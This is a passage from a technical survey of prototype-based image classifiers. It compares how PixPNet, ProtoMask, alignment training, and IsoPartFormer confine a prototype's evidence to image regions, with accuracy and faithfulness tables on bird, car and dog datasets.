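Pixels outside the best cell's window can't affect its latent patch, so no change to them can lower the similarity score. (They could raise it, by creating a better match elsewhere.) This holds for every photograph and every attack, because it follows from the network's structure. How much it tells a reader depends on the size of the window:

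| Network and where it ends | Average share of the photograph in a window | Accuracy on uncropped CUB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling step | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling step | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling step | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling step | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling step | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling step | 52.5% | 79.8% |
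| VGG-19, fifth pooling step | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype model that truly localizes to object parts. That is a fair description of the VGG-13 version that ends at the fourth pooling step, where a central window is 76 pixels wide, but not of the most accurate versions, whose windows can easily contain the whole bird. Using part-sized windows lowers accuracy on birds by about five percentage points, from 80.1% to 75.3%. On Stanford Cars, accuracy was 80.1% with windows averaging 15.8% of the photograph and 86.4% with windows averaging 70.4%. Accuracy also depends on the type of network, and a ResNet-18 with windows of 15.4% reached only 57.2% on birds.

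Comparisons with older models are harder because most of those models used photographs cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's code had no separate validation set and used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, a practice later models inherited. PixPNet's designers instead made their choices using photographs set aside from the training data.

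PixPNet also shortens the explanation. It computes a class's total by adding the scores of that class's ten prototypes, with no weights and no contributions from other classes' prototypes. A reader can therefore account for a class's total with ten numbers, compared with 2,000 scores and 2,000 weights in ProtoPNet. To check that the predicted class has the highest total, the reader would still need the ten scores for every other class.

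The model also provides a cleaner test of the upsampled similarity map, because the correct windows are known. The designers ran their pixel-restoration test on the VGG-13 version with 76-pixel windows. The similarity score recovered fully after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's own map, compared with 84.1% using the upsampled map. The upsampled map therefore ranks pixels badly even in a network whose cells depend on small areas.

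Inside the window, PixPNet's map gives the central pixels more weight with a Gaussian curve. This curve reflects how receptive fields generally behave, not how the network processed the particular photograph. If a window contains a bill, an eye and a crown, the reader can't tell from the map which of them produced the match.

### Training the score to ignore its surroundings

Sacha and colleagues, who devised the misalignment benchmark in 2023, also proposed a way to do better on it. They leave the architecture alone and add a second pass to training:

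1. Compute the similarity map for a randomly chosen prototype of the photograph's class.
2. Enlarge the map, keep the pixels in its top 10% and set all the others to 0.
3. Run this masked picture through the network and compute the prototype's similarity map again.
4. Add the distance between the two maps, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training objective.

They combine this alignment term with masking augmentation, in which half of the training photographs get between one and six random rectangles of grey or noise. Each rectangle is between a tenth and half as wide as the photograph, and likewise for its height. The table shows the benchmark's results for ProtoPNet on CUB, with a weight of 10 for the alignment term:

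| Training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Alignment term | 18.3% | 2.9% | 4.8 | 73.3% | 66.5% |
| Masking augmentation | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Both | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Masking with random rectangles alone produced most of the improvement on birds and raised accuracy by two points. On cars, masking left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28.3%, close to its starting value, while the alignment term lowered it to 1.7%. Using both lowered it to 1.3%, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The second pass makes training about 40% longer, while masking adds almost no time.

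The fall in rank change is the best evidence of improvement, because the steepness of ProtoPNet's similarity formula does not affect it.

The method helped other models unevenly. ProtoPool's activation change fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%. ProtoTree's fell from 6.5% to 1.7% with a moderate weight on the alignment term, but a weight of 10 lowered its accuracy by ten points. TesNet did best with masking alone, which reduced its activation change from 3.4% to 0.1%.

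None of this guarantees anything about a particular photograph. The receptive field is as large as before, and the figures show only that a single attack, run for a fixed number of steps, was less effective. The alignment term is also an imperfect measure of locality, because it compares the whole maps, including cells whose pixels the program has just blanked. Those cells would change even in a network where each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, so the term would penalise that network too.

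### Cutting the picture up first

ProtoMask, which Meinert and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a separate segmentation model to outline objects and parts in a photograph before the classifier processes it. ProtoMask then cuts out a rectangle around each segment, enlarges it and runs it through a ResNet-50 on its own. Each rectangle yields a single vector, so for bird images the model compares a prototype with 11 rectangles instead of 49 cells. The best match gives the similarity score, and projection replaces each prototype with the vector of a rectangle from a training photograph.

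The score can depend only on pixels inside the rectangle, however large the network's receptive field is. But the rectangle usually includes some background around the segment. The segmentation model also uses the whole photograph to decide where to cut, so the choice of rectangles can carry information from elsewhere in the photograph.

Meinert and colleagues tried two segmentation models. SAM2 is a widely used general-purpose model, and SLIT predicts contour lines, which the program turns into segments. They trained all the classifiers in the same way:

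| Model | Input | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | segments | 73.0% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | segments | 60.1% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| ProtoPNet | cropped to the object | 68.6% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| ProtoPNet | whole photograph | 63.5% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| PIP-Net | cropped to the object | 74.4% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

ProtoMask with SAM2 was 4.4 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds, even though ProtoPNet used the dataset's own boxes. Without the boxes, the gap grows to 9.6 points. Some of this advantage probably comes from enlargement, since a bird that fills the frame gives the network more detail. ProtoPNet gains from cropping for the same reason. The choice of segmentation model matters more than the choice of classifier. SLIT cuts the picture into finer and less consistent pieces, which lowered accuracy on birds by 13 points.

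ProtoMask's prototypes mostly do not represent parts. Only 6.1% of them fell consistently on the same body part, compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet. In PRP maps, the average patch covers 42.6% of the bird, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues count this in the model's favour because the patches stay largely on the bird, but a patch that covers nearly half the bird makes it hard to tell which part matched.

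The segmentation is the likely cause. Among photographs of the same species, equivalent segments recurred only about 9% of the time with SAM2 and 7% with SLIT. A wing prototype is of little use if other photographs have no wing segment. Training therefore seems to have produced prototypes for the few segments that recur, such as the whole bird, which would also explain the model's duplicate prototypes.

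### Why a transformer mixes the parts

Cutting a network off at an earlier layer does not help with a vision transformer, because each patch's receptive field is the whole picture after the first attention layer. Attention updates a patch's vector with a weighted average of information from all patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. This mixing builds up over many layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers replaced 5% of the vector for a patch showing the head with information from other parts, only 54% of the final vector would come from the head.

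Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this mixing in the DINO family of transformers. These networks are self-supervised, which means that they learn from photographs without labels. The researchers took the features at one part of a bird and trained a simple linear classifier to predict attributes such as bill colour from them. They then compared the right part with the wrong ones:

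$$\text{part specificity}=\text{precision from the right part}-\text{precision from other parts}$$

If features at the head predict head attributes with an average precision of 60% and features at the wing predict them with 57%, the specificity is only 3 points. For DINOv3, a recent model in the family, features at the wrong part predicted attributes almost as well as features at the right part.

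A low specificity could also reflect real correlations, since birds with black bills may tend to have black legs. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with early masking, which removes the other parts before the network computes any features. Ordinary part-based models use late masking, which selects a part's features after the network has mixed features from different parts. Early masking reduced the leakage substantially, so correlations between attributes can't account for all of it.

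Prototype models from 2025 use self-supervised transformers well but do not address this mixing. Zhu and colleagues form their prototypes from the patch features of DINO and DINOv2, which separate the parts of an object well. They found that a plain ProtoPNet on such a transformer often compares the same object part repeatedly, whereas their prototypes cover more diverse parts. In a later comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, 63.0% of the parts in Zhu and colleagues' model were consistent, compared with 2.5% in a transformer-based ProtoPNet.

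But consistent placement shows little about where the information comes from. The same model's prototypes reliably land on the same part of a car, yet they depend heavily on the rest of it. On Stanford Cars, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 1.9% when the transformer received each displayed region alone, and retraining raised it only to 21.9%.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes iFAM, a model that applies the mask inside the transformer. The first stage processes the whole picture and selects regions. The second stage classifies the picture, with the attention weights to and from excluded patches set to 0 in every layer. Information from outside the selection cannot reach the second stage, but information can still mix between the selected regions.

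Such a mask has to be binary, because a partial one lets weak signals through. This makes the first stage difficult to train, since a binary choice has no useful gradient. Aniraj and colleagues, whose two-stage model gives each part a separate stream, solve this by using the binary mask to compute the output and a soft version to compute the gradient.

### Encoding each part alone

IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues introduced in 2026, extends this separation to the whole decision. For a photograph of a bird, it works as follows:

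1. Use DINOv2 features to find the bird and divide it into six parts, without any annotations of parts.
2. Pass the patches of each part through the transformer with no other patches present. Positions are measured from the centre of the part, not from the corner of the photograph.
3. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, take the patches of both parts from an intermediate layer and pass them together through the last four of the transformer's 40 blocks.
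4. Compare each part and each pair with a learned prototype for every class, and add up the results.

For class *c*, part *k* contributes

$$z_c^{(k)}=s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)$$

where *f* is the part's vector, *P* the class's prototype for that part, *w* the share of the bird that the part covers and *s* a learned scale. A pair's contribution has the same form, except that all pairs have equal weight. The class total is the exact sum of these contributions.

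No contribution can be above 0, so the model predicts the class with the smallest total penalty. For example, if *s* is 100, the head covers 20% of the bird, and the head's cosine similarity is 0.95 with one species' prototype and 0.80 with another's, it contributes −1 to the first species' score and −4 to the second's. The head therefore gives the first species a three-point advantage.

The display lists how much each part and each pair of parts favours the predicted class over the average of the next three classes. Because there are at most 21 terms, the display can account for that whole margin, which a ProtoPNet display of ten prototypes cannot do.

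Keeping the parts separate lowers accuracy slightly. The model reaches 91.9% on CUB, compared with 92.6% with full attention, and loses 1.7 points on cars and 3.1 on aircraft photographs. The following table shows the CUB results for each change to the model. The third column gives the share of a part's evidence that changes when the other parts are removed, and the last column scores how faithful the parts' contributions are.

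| Version | Accuracy | Evidence changed | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformer, full attention | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
| Parts isolated | 89.2% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Part boundaries refined | 89.2% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Pairs added | 90.0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Last blocks trained in isolation | 91.9% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Last blocks trained with full attention instead | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |

The last row shows that ordinary training improved the classifier but made the explanation worse. Training rewards the network for bringing useful information into every patch, whichever part of the bird it comes from. The pairs recover some of what isolation removes, adding 2.9 points on the quarter of test photographs where the parts alone were most ambiguous.

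Tomczyk and colleagues also tested whether a part's stated contribution predicts the effect of removing that part from the photograph. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best of the other models. In another test, they replaced one part with the same part from a picture of a different class. On the fine-grained collections, the inserted part pointed to the class of the picture it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%, while the contributions of the other parts hardly changed.

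The claim that each contribution comes only from its own pixels is slightly too strong. The weight *w* depends on the size of the whole bird, so covering the tail could change the head's contribution. The network that draws the part boundaries also uses features from the whole picture. The 0% figure was presumably measured with the boundaries fixed, because otherwise removing the other parts would change the remaining part's weight. The weight and the boundaries can carry information about size and shape, but far less than unrestricted attention can.

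Pairs also make the display less specific. If the head and wing together provide strong evidence, the model attributes it to the pair and cannot separate each part's contribution. As in AMP, IsoPartFormer's prototypes are learned vectors, so the parts of training images it displays only approximate them.

There is little evidence yet that this separation helps people. In a pilot study with 33 participants, those using IsoPartFormer's explanations picked the correct species from four options 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for Grad-CAM heat maps, 39.4% for ProtoViT and 25.3% for PDiscoFormer. Only the difference from PDiscoFormer is reported as significant.

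### What a saliency map can still add

If the guaranteed region lies entirely on the bird, we know without a saliency map that the background pixels did not produce that score. But a region that includes some reeds may still have matched only because of the feathers.

A saliency map still has the same problems within the region. Meinert and colleagues use PRP within ProtoMask's rectangles, and argue that an inaccurate map does less harm when it can only mark pixels in an informative area. The size of the area determines how much less. In PixPNet's 76-pixel window, a bad map might mark the crown instead of the throat, while in a rectangle around a whole bird, it could mark the wing when the network had used the head. Confining PRP to a region also doesn't make it more sensitive to what a prototype has learned.

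Knowing the region may matter more than having a detailed map. Carmichael and colleagues compared three maps by restoring pixels in a ResNet-18 with small windows. The similarity score recovered fully after 4.1% of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's map, compared with 25.4% using PRP and 96.8% using the enlarged similarity map. PixPNet's map did best even though it shows only a smooth blob within a window. However, the test probably favours compact maps, because scattered pixels still look like noise when the same number in a solid patch already looks like part of a photograph.

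Changing something inside a region is a more direct way to find out what mattered there. The alterations that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues used affect the whole photograph, but if a model is guaranteed to use only the displayed region, we can still tell where they mattered. If changing the hue lowers the head's score in such a model and the region's boundaries stay the same, the cause must be the colours within the head region.

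This still requires someone to think of the right property to change. A head cropped from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed photographs would still contain compression artefacts, so even a model that processed only the head could use those artefacts to match it to a prototype.
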